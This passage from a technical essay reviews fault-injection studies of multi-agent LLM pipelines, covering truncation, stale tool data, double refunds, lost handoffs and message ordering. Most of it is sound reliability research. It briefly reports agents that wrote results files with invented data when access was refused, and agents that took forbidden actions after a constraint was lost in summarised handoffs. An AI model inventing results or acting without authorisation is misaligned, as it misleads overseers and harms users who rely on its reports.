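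The project page for AgentChaos describes the robustness ranking as identical across four models. Its own figures for HumanEval contradict this:

| Points lost with | EvoMAC | AutoGen | MAD | MapCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5 | 19.4 | 24.2 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 | 18.3 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.9 | 15.4 | 17.7 | 46.5 |
| Seed-1.8 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 19.1 | 46.8 |

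MapCoder loses the most points with every model, but the order of the other systems depends on the model. EvoMAC loses the fewest with Claude but the second most with each of the other models. MAD loses the second most with Claude but the fewest with GPT-5.2 and Seed-1.8. With Seed-1.8, the three systems other than MapCoder are within 1.5 points of each other, which is too close to rank.

The page also concludes that architecture determines robustness and the model does not. This looks right for MapCoder, since changing the model moves its loss by less than three points, while the gap to the next worst system is always at least 24 points. It doesn't look right for the other three systems, because changing the model moves each one's loss by between five and six and a half points, about as much as changing the system does. MapCoder is also the only pipeline of the four, so its weakness could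 come from something in its design other than the pipeline structure.

Still, a pipeline would plausibly suffer because each agent builds on the previous one's output, so an early error affects every later step. A single early fault lowered the success of pipeline systems by up to 84 points. For persistent faults, the largest drop was 62 points, also for MapCoder. A persistent fault includes the early call, so it should do at least as much damage as a single fault of the same type. Its maximum is presumably lower because the two figures average over different sets of faults. Compound faults in the reply text lowered MapCoder's success by up to 86 points.

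### Why truncation does more harm than a server error

Truncated replies caused the largest losses in these tests. Garbled text lowered scores by less than 7 points, although the AgentChaos documentation calls value faults the most dangerous kind because they look most like valid output. Perhaps a model can still interpret text with a few broken characters, or can immediately detect that something is wrong.

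A truncated reply can be harder to detect than a server error. When a server error occurs, either a program catches it and retries the call, or an agent reads "Internal Server Error" and recognizes it as a failure. A truncated reply can look like a complete one. If a planner writes three instructions and only the first survives, the worker looks up the delivery date, reports it and stops, as instructed. The verifier may notice that nobody compared the date with the refund rule, but no error message prompts it to check.

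The model call has no equivalent of a checksum, so it breaks the third assumption, that the receiver can recognise a damaged message as damaged. A few lines of ordinary code could restore part of this check. When a reply reaches the length limit, model services normally attach a marker that gives length as the reason for stopping, and the code could check the marker and ask for the rest before any agent reads the reply. One of the compound faults sets this marker as well as cutting the text. Checking the marker wouldn't help when the connection drops or a proxy cuts the text without leaving one. For those cases, the planner could end every set of instructions with an agreed closing line, and the program could reject any that lack it.

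### Repetition, rewording and faulty tools

ReliabilityBench, Gupta's benchmark from January 2026, jointly varies the number of runs per task (*k*), how heavily the tester rewords the request (ε) and the intensity of tool faults (λ). At ε = 0.1, the benchmark swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the conditions. At ε = 0.2, it also paraphrases, adds irrelevant details and has the user correct themselves midway. At λ = 0.2, between 15% and 20% of tool calls go wrong, through timeouts, rate limits, partial or stale data, or renamed fields. The resulting surface, *R*(*k*, ε, λ), gives the probability that all *k* runs of a reworded task succeed under those faults.

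Measuring all three together makes sense for a shop, because the problems can occur at once. An agent that can handle a customer who writes "the kettle, sorry, I mean the coat", or a slow database, may not be able to handle both together.

Gupta used the benchmark to compare two common agent designs. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls. A Reflexion agent also writes a critique of its failures and tries to learn from it. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Reflexion recovered from 35 of 52 and made more extra tool calls per fault. Gupta suggests that the reflection may amplify the faults.

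The evidence for that is weak. If the two designs were equally good at recovering, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in eight. Gupta also reports that faults lowered ReAct's success rate by 7.5 points and Reflexion's by 10.0, but attributes the same drops, from 97.5% to 90.0% and from 96.3% to 86.3%, to rewording elsewhere in the study. In a separate experiment with mixed faults at the same intensity, the two designs together still passed 96.25% of runs, which is hard to reconcile with drops of that size. The finding that rate limits do the most harm is based on 75 successes in 80 runs, compared with 79 in 80 for timeouts.

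*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* covers 25 tasks, three agent frameworks and two sizes of the same open model, with three runs each. Under faults, the average task-completion score, as judged by another language model, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The 120-billion-parameter model kept no greater share of its score than the 20-billion-parameter model. The larger model finished 91.1% of faulted runs and the smaller one 95.6%, though that difference could be due to chance.

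The 60% drop comes from a stress test and doesn't predict the drop in ordinary use. Permanent faults, which retrying doesn't overcome, make up 91% of the mix because people report bugs that keep happening and seldom report glitches that go away. On the other hand, no fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs meant to include one, in some cases because the agent answered without using its tools. Excluding those 55 runs raises the drop to 67%.

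### Tools that answer promptly with a wrong value

A tool can also return a false answer on time and in the right format. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025), an early framework, compared this fault with tools that were unreachable, slow or stuck. The tasks were simple, such as splitting a restaurant bill, and each fault lasted the whole run. Slow tools caused no wrong answers in 45 runs. When the framework scrambled a tool's output beyond recognition, agents mostly ignored the tool and worked out the answer themselves. When it shifted the output slightly, they gave a wrong answer without any warning in 24 of 45 runs, according to the counts for each model, though the paper's discussion gives 26.

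The same contrast appears in *AgentCheck*, where agents coped far better with tools that failed openly than with tools that returned bad data. In one case, the user asks for India's most recent population figure, and the interceptor replaces the tool's current answer, about 1.43 billion, with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three of the five agent configurations reported the old number as current. The other two noticed the year in the response and gave the newer figure. All five received the year, so each could have detected the fault, but only by checking whether a 2011 figure answers a question about today. The researchers wrote these data-quality cases themselves, so the exact pass rate depends on how hard they made them.

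Retries don't help with faults that return no error, because nothing triggers the retry. *AgentCheck* tested the weakest configuration, which was built on Llama, with a wrapper that repeats failed calls. Passes rose from three in ten to ten in ten on timeouts and from five to ten on server errors, but fell from four to three on stale data and from three to two on answers to the wrong question.

The retry wrapper also raised passes on refused permissions from three to ten, but this improvement is suspect. A real refusal normally stands however often the agent asks. The interceptor changes only one chosen call, so the repeated call probably got the real, successful answer. This is another example of the problem with single faults, and a refusal that persisted across retries would have been a better test.

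For the refund pipeline, the dangerous case is an order database that promptly returns the delivery date of the customer's previous order, which arrived 11 days ago. Every message is well formed, and the shop pays £80 that it shouldn't. A second copy of the worker would read the same wrong date and reach the same decision. A comparison with a source outside the database, such as the courier's tracking page, can catch the error. So can a program that checks whether the order number in the reply matches the one in the request. These checks are specific to the data, and someone has to write them for each tool.

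### How the error reaches the agent

Even when an error is reported openly, its effect depends on where the agent reads it. Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, keeping the error text the same but changing its place in the conversation. Errors normally appear as the tool's result. When a temporary error appeared there, five of the six models in the main experiment repeated the call, which was the right step, in at most 37% of cases. When the same error appeared as a note in the user's part of the conversation, those five nearly always took the right step.

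The sixth model, Llama-3.1-8B, had the opposite problem. The note replaced the record of the failed call, and without that record the model kept calling the tool after errors that retrying could not fix. Adding the sentence "Do not call any tool again." did not stop it in any of 60 cases, but putting a new user message after the failed call stopped it in 59. Woo and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the failed call in the conversation and adding the note after it, though one of the models did slightly worse that way.

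They also built this into the software that runs the model and tested it on a coding agent that had to fetch data and write a results file. When the data service refused access, the agent with the added note reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the note, one model reported the problem in 67% of runs and wrote a results file with invented data in 33%. Another model did each in 50% of runs. There were only six tasks, so the percentages are rough.

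A fault model for agents needs to specify an error's wording and where it appears, which older fault models could leave out. "Database returns a 503" is a complete description for an ordinary program, which handles the error according to its status code. Two test tools that inject the same 503 into the same agent pipeline can get different results if one puts it in the tool's reply and the other puts it in a user message.

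### A payment whose confirmation gets lost

After a temporary error, Woo and colleagues add a note to tell the model that a retry should succeed. They warn against giving this advice for tools that change something, because a timeout doesn't prove that the action failed.

Suppose a customer returns a £30 kettle within the 30 days, and the decider asks the payment service to refund it. The service issues the refund, but its confirmation gets lost, so the decider sees a timeout. It would see the same timeout if its request had got lost and the service had refunded nothing. The decider can't tell which happened, so its response has to be right in both cases.

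| Response to the timeout | Request got lost | Confirmation got lost |
|---|---|---|
| Assume success | £0 paid, customer expects £30 | £30 paid |
| Assume failure and stop | £0 paid | £30 paid, customer told it failed |
| Retry | £30 paid | £60 paid |
| Retry with an idempotency key | £30 paid | £30 paid |
| Read back, then retry with the key if unpaid | £30 paid | £30 paid, no second request |

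An idempotency key is a label that identifies one intended action. The decider's program attaches the same key to every attempt at this refund. The payment service stores each key it receives, and if a key arrives again, it returns the earlier result without paying again. This works only if the service supports idempotency keys.

The key prevents a double payment, but if the retry times out too, the shop still doesn't know whether it has paid at all and can't give the customer an answer. The program can find out with a read-back, which checks whether the payment service has a refund with that key. If it does, the job is done. If it doesn't, the program retries with the same key, because the first request may merely be late. It could arrive just after the read-back, and without the shared key both refunds would go through and the customer would get £60. If the read-back can't establish whether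 the refund exists, the program leaves the refund open for a person to settle.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested each of these safeguards in a runtime, the program that carries out an agent's tool calls. An interceptor let each action take effect and then dropped or delayed the reply. The simpler runtimes repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full one in none. The 66 reflects the mix of actions in the test. Every alert and ticket update went through twice, but changes to a case's status never did, because the target accepted a change only if the case still had the expected earlier status, which the first change had already altered.

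With the key but without the read-back, no action took effect twice, but in every trial that produced a result, the runtime could not determine whether the action had happened. With the read-back, it resolved all of them. The full runtime handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, though an unknown share of the slowdown came from keeping tamper-evident records. The full runtime gave up liveness to keep safety by not marking an action as finished without such a record. When Xu made record writes fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

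Many tests of agents can't find double payments. When Gupta's injector produces a timeout, it returns the error message without running the tool, so a retry is always harmless. To reproduce the double refund for the kettle, the interceptor has to forward the request to a test copy of the payment service, wait for the payment to complete, and then discard the reply. The tester then counts the refunds in the ledger.

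Retries by a live agent carry a further risk that Xu's experiment couldn't measure, because it replayed model outputs captured in advance. An ordinary program retries by sending an identical request. After a timeout, an agent chooses its next action again, and may write "kettle refund" where it first wrote "refund for kettle", or send £30.00 as two payments of £15. Xu's runtime calculates the key partly from the contents of the request, so a changed request gets a different key, and the payment service may treat it as new. The planner could also respond to the delay by restarting the whole task, which would then get a new key.

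The shop can avoid this by creating the key when the customer's request arrives, before any agent reads it, and having the program attach the key to every payment made for that request. The payment service should reject a second payment with the same key but a different amount. The test should use a live model and drop the confirmation several times in a row, because the agent is most likely to try something new after its first retry has failed.

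## Losing, delaying and altering messages between agents

The decider gets a timeout when the payment service's confirmation is lost, but a message between agents can lose part of its content without any such signal. The third assumption, that a receiver can tell when a message is damaged, may or may not hold, depending on the kind of damage and who checks for it.

### The end-to-end principle

Network engineers learned early that checking messages along the way isn't enough. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a network at MIT whose gateways, the computers that passed data between local networks, used a checksum on every hop. One gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data inside its own memory. The checksums covered only the journey between gateways, so they missed the swaps. Programmers who believed the network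 was reliable sent an operating system's source files through this gateway many times, and ended up comparing the files with old listings by hand.

Saltzer and his co-authors conclude that only the programs at the two ends can determine whether a transfer is correct, so the final check belongs there. This is the end-to-end principle. To copy a file safely, the receiving program reads the finished copy back from its disk, calculates a checksum and returns it to the sender, which compares it with the checksum of the original. Checks inside the network reduce retries but can't replace the final check. The principle also applies to receipts, because a network can confirm that a message arrived but not that the recipient acted on it, which is what the sender usually needs to confirm.

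Zhou and colleagues found that lower-level network checks still work in agent pipelines. In 3,600 runs, they disturbed the network between agents but did not alter the messages directly. They recorded no effect on what the agents received in 36% of the runs. They found no case in which corrupted packets led an agent to accept a corrupted message, presumably because checksums caught the damage and the network sent the packets again. Duplicated packets didn't produce duplicated messages either, but retries by the application consistently did.

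The third assumption therefore holds for packets. The same runs showed that a tester needn't imitate every network problem separately, because packet loss, an irregular delay and a broken connection can all reach the agent as the same timeout. Zhou and colleagues therefore injected their main faults directly into the messages.

### Three injection points and three topologies

They don't inject faults into the message that hands the task to the first agent, because losing it can stop the pipeline from starting. They use three later injection points:

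- A *request* carries instructions or a tool query. In the refund pipeline, the planner asks the worker to look up the delivery date.
- An *observation* brings back the result, such as the order database's answer.
- An *evidence handoff* passes finished evidence to the agent that will check it or decide on it. The worker sends the verifier the delivery date, the refund rule and a provisional conclusion.

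They built three topologies. Sequential is the original refund pipeline, with four agents in a line. Flat adds a direct message from the worker to the decider, carrying a second copy of the evidence. In Hierarchical, a supervisor delegates to the worker, gets the evidence back, and does the checking and deciding itself.

The main experiment injects six faults, five of them in the evidence handoff. The handoff message may never arrive, miss its deadline, or arrive well formed but without some of the required evidence (which Zhou and colleagues call partial content). Its content may also be altered (semantic corruption), or an old message may arrive in its place (stale replay). The sixth fault loses the request. All six affect only communication, whereas Jia and colleagues also inject faults inside the agents. Each fault has 2,700 scheduled runs (100 tasks, three models, three topologies and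 three repetitions), each with a matching clean run.

Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in task failure. The failure rate was about 97% in Sequential and Hierarchical, but 47% in Flat. The overall figure includes tasks that the pipeline would have failed anyway. Clean-conditional loss, which counts only pairs with a successful clean run, was between 96.5% and 97.2% in Sequential and Hierarchical. In Flat it ranged from 36.8% to 61.6%, depending on the model.

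### Which failures stay silent

About two thirds of the failures have complete detection records. Of these, 20.7% were silent, but the share varies widely between faults.

| Fault | Share of recorded failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Partial content in the handoff | 76.2% |
| Semantic corruption of the handoff | 26.3% |
| Stale replay of the handoff | 10.0% |
| Lost request | 2.3% |
| Lost handoff | 0% |
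| Handoff missed its deadline | 0% |

A timer can detect when a handoff never arrives and leaves the next agent with nothing to work on. But if the handoff arrives without the delivery date, the verifier still has a readable message and continues. Such partial content accounts for 69.6% of the silent failures, and without it the overall share of silent failures would be about 8%.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, found a similar contrast with newer models and a different design. A main agent must work out which of three candidates qualifies and calculate a figure, using facts that other agents hold privately. In each faulted version of a task, one of those agents at first either ignores the request, gives a true but incomplete answer, or gives a plausible answer about the wrong place, period or measure. The main agent can always ask again.

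Most of the 13 models tested lost no more than 3.3 percentage points of accuracy when a reply was missing, though one lost 47. Receiving an answer from the wrong context lowered accuracy by between 6 and 79 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 45.8%, while Claude Opus 5's fell only from 96.7% to 90.7%. The difference depended largely on whether the model questioned the answer, which Claude Opus 5 did in 90.8% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 46.6%.

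In Huang and colleagues' tests, incomplete answers did less harm than answers from the wrong context, which looks like the reverse of the pattern in Zhou and colleagues' silent failures. This is probably because the tasks differ. Huang and colleagues' main agent often needs the missing number for a calculation, so it encounters the gap when it tries to calculate. A verifier that only has to approve a report can do so without the missing fact.

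### Why a checksum cannot detect a missing constraint

Suppose the worker finds the 30-day rule but writes only "The coat arrived and the customer has returned it." The worker's program calculates a checksum from this sentence, and the verifier's program calculates the same one. The match confirms that the verifier received what the worker wrote, but it can't detect the missing rule, because the worker left it out before the program calculated the checksum. The same problem occurs when an agent between the worker and the verifier summarises the evidence, because the summary gets its own valid checksum.

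A digital signature is stronger than a checksum because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. In *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one agent listed the mandatory requirements in a user's request and passed the list to the agents doing the work. Ordinary code then checked the final decision against the list. When an intermediary altered a requirement, pipelines with unsigned lists broke a requirement in 79.2% of runs. Pipelines with signed lists never did, because they detected the change and stopped.

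Even without tampering, the pipelines with signed lists broke a requirement in 14.6% of runs. The first agent had captured the key requirement correctly in only 80.9% of its lists, and the violations disappeared when the researchers supplied a correct list. These rates come from a small model, Qwen3-8B, on tasks designed so that a lost requirement would lead to a bad decision.

A constraint can also lose its force even when messages still mention it. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer notes that nobody has approved sharing a document. The missing approval is described in the handoff as a formality, and the next agent asks to send the document. The reviewer's finding always kept its force when the researchers passed it on directly, but lost it in 97.2% of cases after a simulated series of summaries. The setup made such losses likely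 because the researchers told the last agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to treat mere caveats as obstacles.

Sun and colleagues then restored the finding in 64 damaged handoffs, with the unmet condition, the person responsible for it, the instruction to stop and a permitted alternative. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the last agent to check its authorisation also cut the rate, to 1.6%, but did not repair the handoffs.

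Some handoffs lose information even when no fault is injected. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), one agent delegates programming work to another, which sees only what the first agent writes to it. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the first agent had a detail that the programmer needed but never passed it on. This is a minimum, because details that arrived after the programmer had written the code were counted as programming errors. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers issues that practitioners reported, and only 2.6% of those were communication problems. The two figures measure different things, but one likely reason for the gap is that people report only the problems they notice, as with tool incidents.

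### Checking for what is missing

Saltzer and his co-authors could rely on a checksum because the original file was available for comparison, but the verifier has no complete version of the worker's message. An end-to-end check for the refund pipeline therefore has to start from what the decision requires: the right order number, a delivery date and the refund rule.

Asking another model whether anything is missing works poorly. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave models the transcript of a medical consultation and had them score a note written from it. They then compared each flawed note's score with that of a correct version. Across eight ways of asking, the models scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, and guessing would give 50%.

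Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct ones. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models also detect missing text much better when a placeholder marks the gap.

The shop's problem is easier than a doctor's because the shop knows in advance which few facts a refund decision needs. The worker's message can have a labelled field for each fact, and ordinary code can reject a message with an empty or missing field before any agent reads it. This check catches a missing date but not a wrong one. It also can't catch a requirement that nobody thought to include, such as a longer refund period for Christmas presents.

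### A lost observation and a lost handoff

The damage from a lost message depends on whether the pipeline can get the information again. Zhou and colleagues show this with their Admin tasks, in which agents look things up in an online shop's administration pages. The table gives success rates with the DeepSeek model on tasks the pipeline completed when no message was lost.

| Topology | Lost request | Lost observation | Lost handoff |
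|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

The worker in these tasks repeatedly opens a page, reads it and decides where to look next, so if a page of results gets lost, it may retrieve the information again. Zhou and colleagues traced 110 runs in Sequential and Hierarchical that lost an observation. In 82 of them, a later table of results reached the worker, and 74 of those succeeded. In the other 28, no later table reached the worker, and all failed.

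The worker has finished searching by the time of the handoff. None of the 110 matching runs that lost a handoff made another tool call, and none succeeded. The same would happen in the refund pipeline if the worker's evidence was lost on the way to the verifier. The order database would still hold the delivery date, but no agent would have a reason to look it up again.

A lost observation isn't always this easy to recover. In the Reddit, software and office tasks, no matched run succeeded after losing a request or an observation, and the traces show no later step that collected the evidence again. A tester therefore can't rank faults by injection point alone. They also need to know, for each message, whether a later step would obtain the same information, and a trace of a clean run can suggest where to look.

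### How much the second path helps

Under faults, Flat succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for Sequential and 3.2% for Hierarchical. The choice of faults favours Flat, which is the Sequential pipeline with a second path for the evidence. Five of the six faults affect the handoff, the only one of the three injection points where that path helps, so the result does not establish that Flat is a better way of organising agents in general.

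In matched runs, Flat's advantage over Sequential came almost entirely from cases where the handoff was lost. Flat's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher in those cases, but the two were within half a point of each other when the request was lost and within 0.7 points when the observation was lost. Averaged equally across the three types of loss, Flat's advantage was about 22 points.

The experiment also protects the second copy from every handoff fault, because the worker sends it directly to the decider before the interceptor acts. A real problem, such as an outage at the worker's end, could easily stop both messages.

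The scoring also affects the comparison, because a right answer can count as a failure if the delivered evidence doesn't support it. With a single path, a lost handoff makes success under this rule almost impossible. The share of right answers may therefore have been higher than the 3% success rate.

The same rule probably explains an odd result in Flat. On software tasks, partial content in the handoff caused failure in every run, while corrupted content caused failure in only 3.1%. The decider had an undamaged copy of the evidence in both cases, so missing information alone seems unlikely to explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the explicit evidence that these tasks require. In some of the silent failures from partial content, checking may therefore have failed even though the answer was not wrong.

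The finding about lost handoffs holds despite these objections. Switching from Sequential to Flat fixed 584 failed runs and caused no new failures. This shows that a decider can use an intact second copy, and that the copy must branch off after the worker has the evidence and before the fault occurs. It doesn't show how often a real fault would leave the second path intact.

Flat also barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of Sequential runs and 16.6% of Flat runs with complete records. Because Flat has far fewer failures overall, silent ones make up 51.6% of its failures, compared with 18.6% in Sequential. An operator who added the second path would see far fewer errors in the logs, but about as many failures would still go unnoticed.

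Zhou and colleagues also compared changing the topology with changing the model, on 1,408 faulted cases shared by all configurations. Switching to Flat rescued between 19.3% and 27.0% of failures, while switching models rescued between 0.2% and 4.5%. The small effect of switching models may not hold for other models, since the three tested were DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, none of them among the strongest available. In Huang and colleagues' tests, where agents could ask a colleague again, the choice of model changed the damage from a misleading answer by more than 70 points. A better model helps most when the pipeline lets it follow up on answers it identifies as doubtful.

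### Repairing delivery and repairing content

Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection in 1,098 runs. The first resends messages that don't arrive and suppresses duplicates. The second checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and collects it again from the source if it isn't.

Resubmission and duplicate suppression together fixed 72 of the 106 failures seen without protection, and evidence checks fixed the other 34, with no overlap. Resubmission and duplicate suppression raised the success rate from 0% to 100% for lost and duplicated messages. Evidence checks raised it from 55.6% to 100% for partial content and from 50% to 100% for evidence with a corrupted identity. Resubmission hardly helped with damaged content, because the message had arrived and nothing triggered another attempt.

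The perfect scores come from one family of tasks. On Reddit tasks, evidence checks raised success from 44.4% to 77.8% for partial content and from 33.3% to 77.8% for semantic corruption. The success rate without faults was also 77.8%, so the checks offset the faults but did not make the tasks themselves easier.

A message that seems lost may only be late, so resubmitting it requires a way to suppress duplicates. The network can't remove these duplicates because it treats a resubmission as a new message, as Saltzer and colleagues point out. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents repeat an action after a timeout. When the first request had gone through and the agent could check, frontier models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Waiting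 longer before checking helps only if the delay has a known limit. Allowing an idempotency key on every action cut the rate of duplicates across the tested conditions from 28% to 4%. Messages between agents likewise need an identifier that stays the same when they are resubmitted.

Evidence checks have a different limit, which is that the pipeline needs an undamaged source to replace any bad evidence they detect. Zhou and colleagues tested this limit by corrupting more and more of the messages. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 18, first without protection and then with both kinds.

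| Messages that the fault corrupts | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| First handoff only | 0, then 18 | 18, then 18 |
| First handoff and every replacement | 0, then 0 | 18, then 18 |
| Every path for the evidence | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

With 18 runs in each cell, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 82%, but the pattern is still clear. Sequential recovered with protection when the replacement evidence arrived undamaged, and neither protection nor a second path helped once the fault reached every path. The agents' actions on the website succeeded throughout, so the failures were in the evidence for those actions. In the shop, this would be a correct refusal that nobody could justify to the customer.

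Sending a message over more routes helps only to the extent that the routes fail independently. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) sends each message over five routes, three with the full text and two with only a short digest of it. The receiver accepts the text if at least three routes agree on the digest. This defeats an attacker who controls two routes, but if all five run through one provider, anyone who controls that provider controls the message. Spreading the routes over three providers, with at most two routes each, protects against the loss of any one provider. All the routes in the experiments shared one backend, so the tests show that the counting works but don't measure how independent real routes are.

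Sending a message over separate routes also can't correct the sender's mistakes. If the worker omits the delivery date, all five copies arrive without it, and three verifiers that read them could all approve the refund. The verifiers need evidence from a source the fault hasn't affected, such as the courier's tracking page when the order database is wrong.

Collecting evidence twice for every request is wasteful when most messages arrive intact. Zhou and colleagues compared always collecting it a second time with doing so only after a failed check. In clean runs, the conditional version never collected evidence again, which saved two web requests per run (15.4% in Sequential and 13.3% in Flat) with no change in task success. This approach works only if the check detects bad evidence. If the database returns a plausible but wrong date, a check that tests only whether a date is present will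 pass it, and the pipeline will never consult the courier.

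## Changing the order and timing of messages

A pipeline's answer can depend on the order in which messages arrive, even when they all arrive intact. Under the second assumption, that the same inputs in the same order give the same state, repeating a run exactly should give the same result. To find out what would have happened in a different order, a tester first has to work out which other orders were possible.

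### Happened-before order

Computers in a network have no shared clock precise enough to settle which of two events came first. In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), Lamport therefore defined order without clocks. One event happened before another if:

- the same process did both, the first one earlier;
- the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt; or
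- a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

If no chain connects two events in either direction, they are concurrent. Neither can have influenced the other, and another run could reverse them.

Suppose the shop has three workers investigate the coat at the same time and post their reports to a shared log. Report *A* gives the delivery date, *B* the refund rule and *C* the customer's purchase history. The verifier reads *A* and *B* and posts *D*, which compares the delivery date with the refund rule. The decider then reads all four. *A*, *B* and *C* are concurrent with each other. *D* must follow *A* and *B*, but it is concurrent with *C*.

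Four messages have 24 possible arrangements. *D* comes after both *A* and *B* in a third of them, which leaves eight valid orders: *A*, *B*, *D* with *C* in any of four positions, and the same four with *A* and *B* swapped. A test that used the other 16 would show the decider a comparison posted before the facts it compares, which can't happen with a shared log. (With direct messages it could, if *A* were delayed on its way to the decider.)

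### Copies fed the same log

State machine replication is Schneider's method of running identical copies of a service. The servers first agree on a single order for all requests and record it in a log. Concurrent requests can go in any order, provided every copy uses the same one. A deterministic program fed the same log always reaches the same state, so the copies stay identical, and one that crashes can recover by replaying the log.

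With language agents, this argument can fail at any model call. Models normally pick each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the model always pick the most probable token, so its replies should be repeatable. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines sent a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. Two copies of an agent given this prompt would therefore have matched word for word less than 8% of the time.

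The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A model server processes several users' requests as a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The reply therefore depends on how busy the server is, which the log doesn't record. Thinking Machines rewrote the operations to keep the order fixed, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fastest version of the fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

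A team that uses a model hosted by another company usually can't make this change, but it can still compare copies by their decisions instead of their wording. The Feynman replies first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so a word-for-word comparison would have reported a fault where there was none.

### The same messages in another order

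An agent's prompt joins the messages into one text, and *MOC* (2026) notes that their relative positions can affect the reply. Unlike an ordinary program, an agent that adds up three invoices may therefore get a different total when their order changes.

Most measurements of order sensitivity vary which agent speaks first. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one strong and two weak models discuss multiple-choice questions for four rounds and then vote. When the strong and weak models started with different answers and the team chose one of those answers, it chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Accuracy fell much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%.

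*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested all 24 orders of four roles on invented credit applications. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the approval rate varied by 59 percentage points across orders. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the paper reports a range of 14 points in one place and more than 21 in another. In *Everyone Contributes!* (2025), the accuracy of three models on a general knowledge test ranged from 48% to 78% depending on their order, and the two worst orders both ended with the smallest model.

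Changing the speaking order in these experiments also changes the content of the messages, because each agent reads what earlier ones wrote. The results are useful for choosing a topology, but the program normally fixes the speaking order, and a slow network won't change it.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a timing fault in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*. Their agents first answered independently, then read one another's answers and revised their own. Putting the correct answers last raised accuracy by 22.8 points for a small Qwen model and by about 3 to 4 points for GPT-4o-mini. Because the experimenters used the answer key to choose the order, these gains show how large the effect can get rather than its usual size. Later messages had more influence in this experiment, whereas the first speaker had more in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.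 The two findings are compatible because a first speaker can shape everything written afterwards, while Zhang, Zheng and colleagues reordered answers that had already been written.

In the same study, random order was about as accurate as a fixed one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) likewise reports 86.9% accuracy with shuffled agents, against 87.2% in the standard order, and concludes that its method does not depend on order. Average accuracy can't show this, because it stays the same if shuffling makes as many answers wrong as it corrects. A tester needs to count how many answers change. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) found that reordering the turns of a dialogue changed 8.5% to 18.5% of answers on synthetic questions, though it treats this as a secondary result because the scoring methods varied between datasets.

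Message order probably matters less when agents have already chosen an answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), debaters ended with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. The shop's decider has no earlier answer to keep, so these figures are little reason to expect that message order won't affect it.

### Permuting a recorded run

To test order in the refund pipeline, the tester can:

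1. record a clean run, noting which messages each agent had read before it wrote its own;
2. work out the valid orders, which are the eight above;
3. replay the run in each order; and
4. compare the end states, including the payments ledger, the order record and the evidence for the decision.

Each order, including the original, needs many runs. Suppose the decider wrongly pays in 10% of runs whatever the order. Two runs will then disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, whether their orders are the same or different. Only disagreement beyond that level is evidence that order matters.

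The number of possible orders grows quickly, and ten independent reports can arrive in about 3.6 million. Tools that explore schedules for ordinary programs skip orders that must lead to the same state as one already tested. For example, swapping two concurrent messages to different recipients changes nothing that either recipient sees. Testers can skip such swaps for agents too, but not swaps of two messages that the same agent reads. Since the first and last positions seem to matter most, a reasonable compromise is to test each of the ten reports once at the front and once at the end, which takes about 20 orders.

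If the decider is sensitive to message order, the shop can have a program wait for all four messages and present them to the decider in the same order for every customer, regardless of when each arrives. The pipeline then has to wait for the slowest worker, and the decider may still give too much weight to whichever message comes last.

### Deterministic simulation testing

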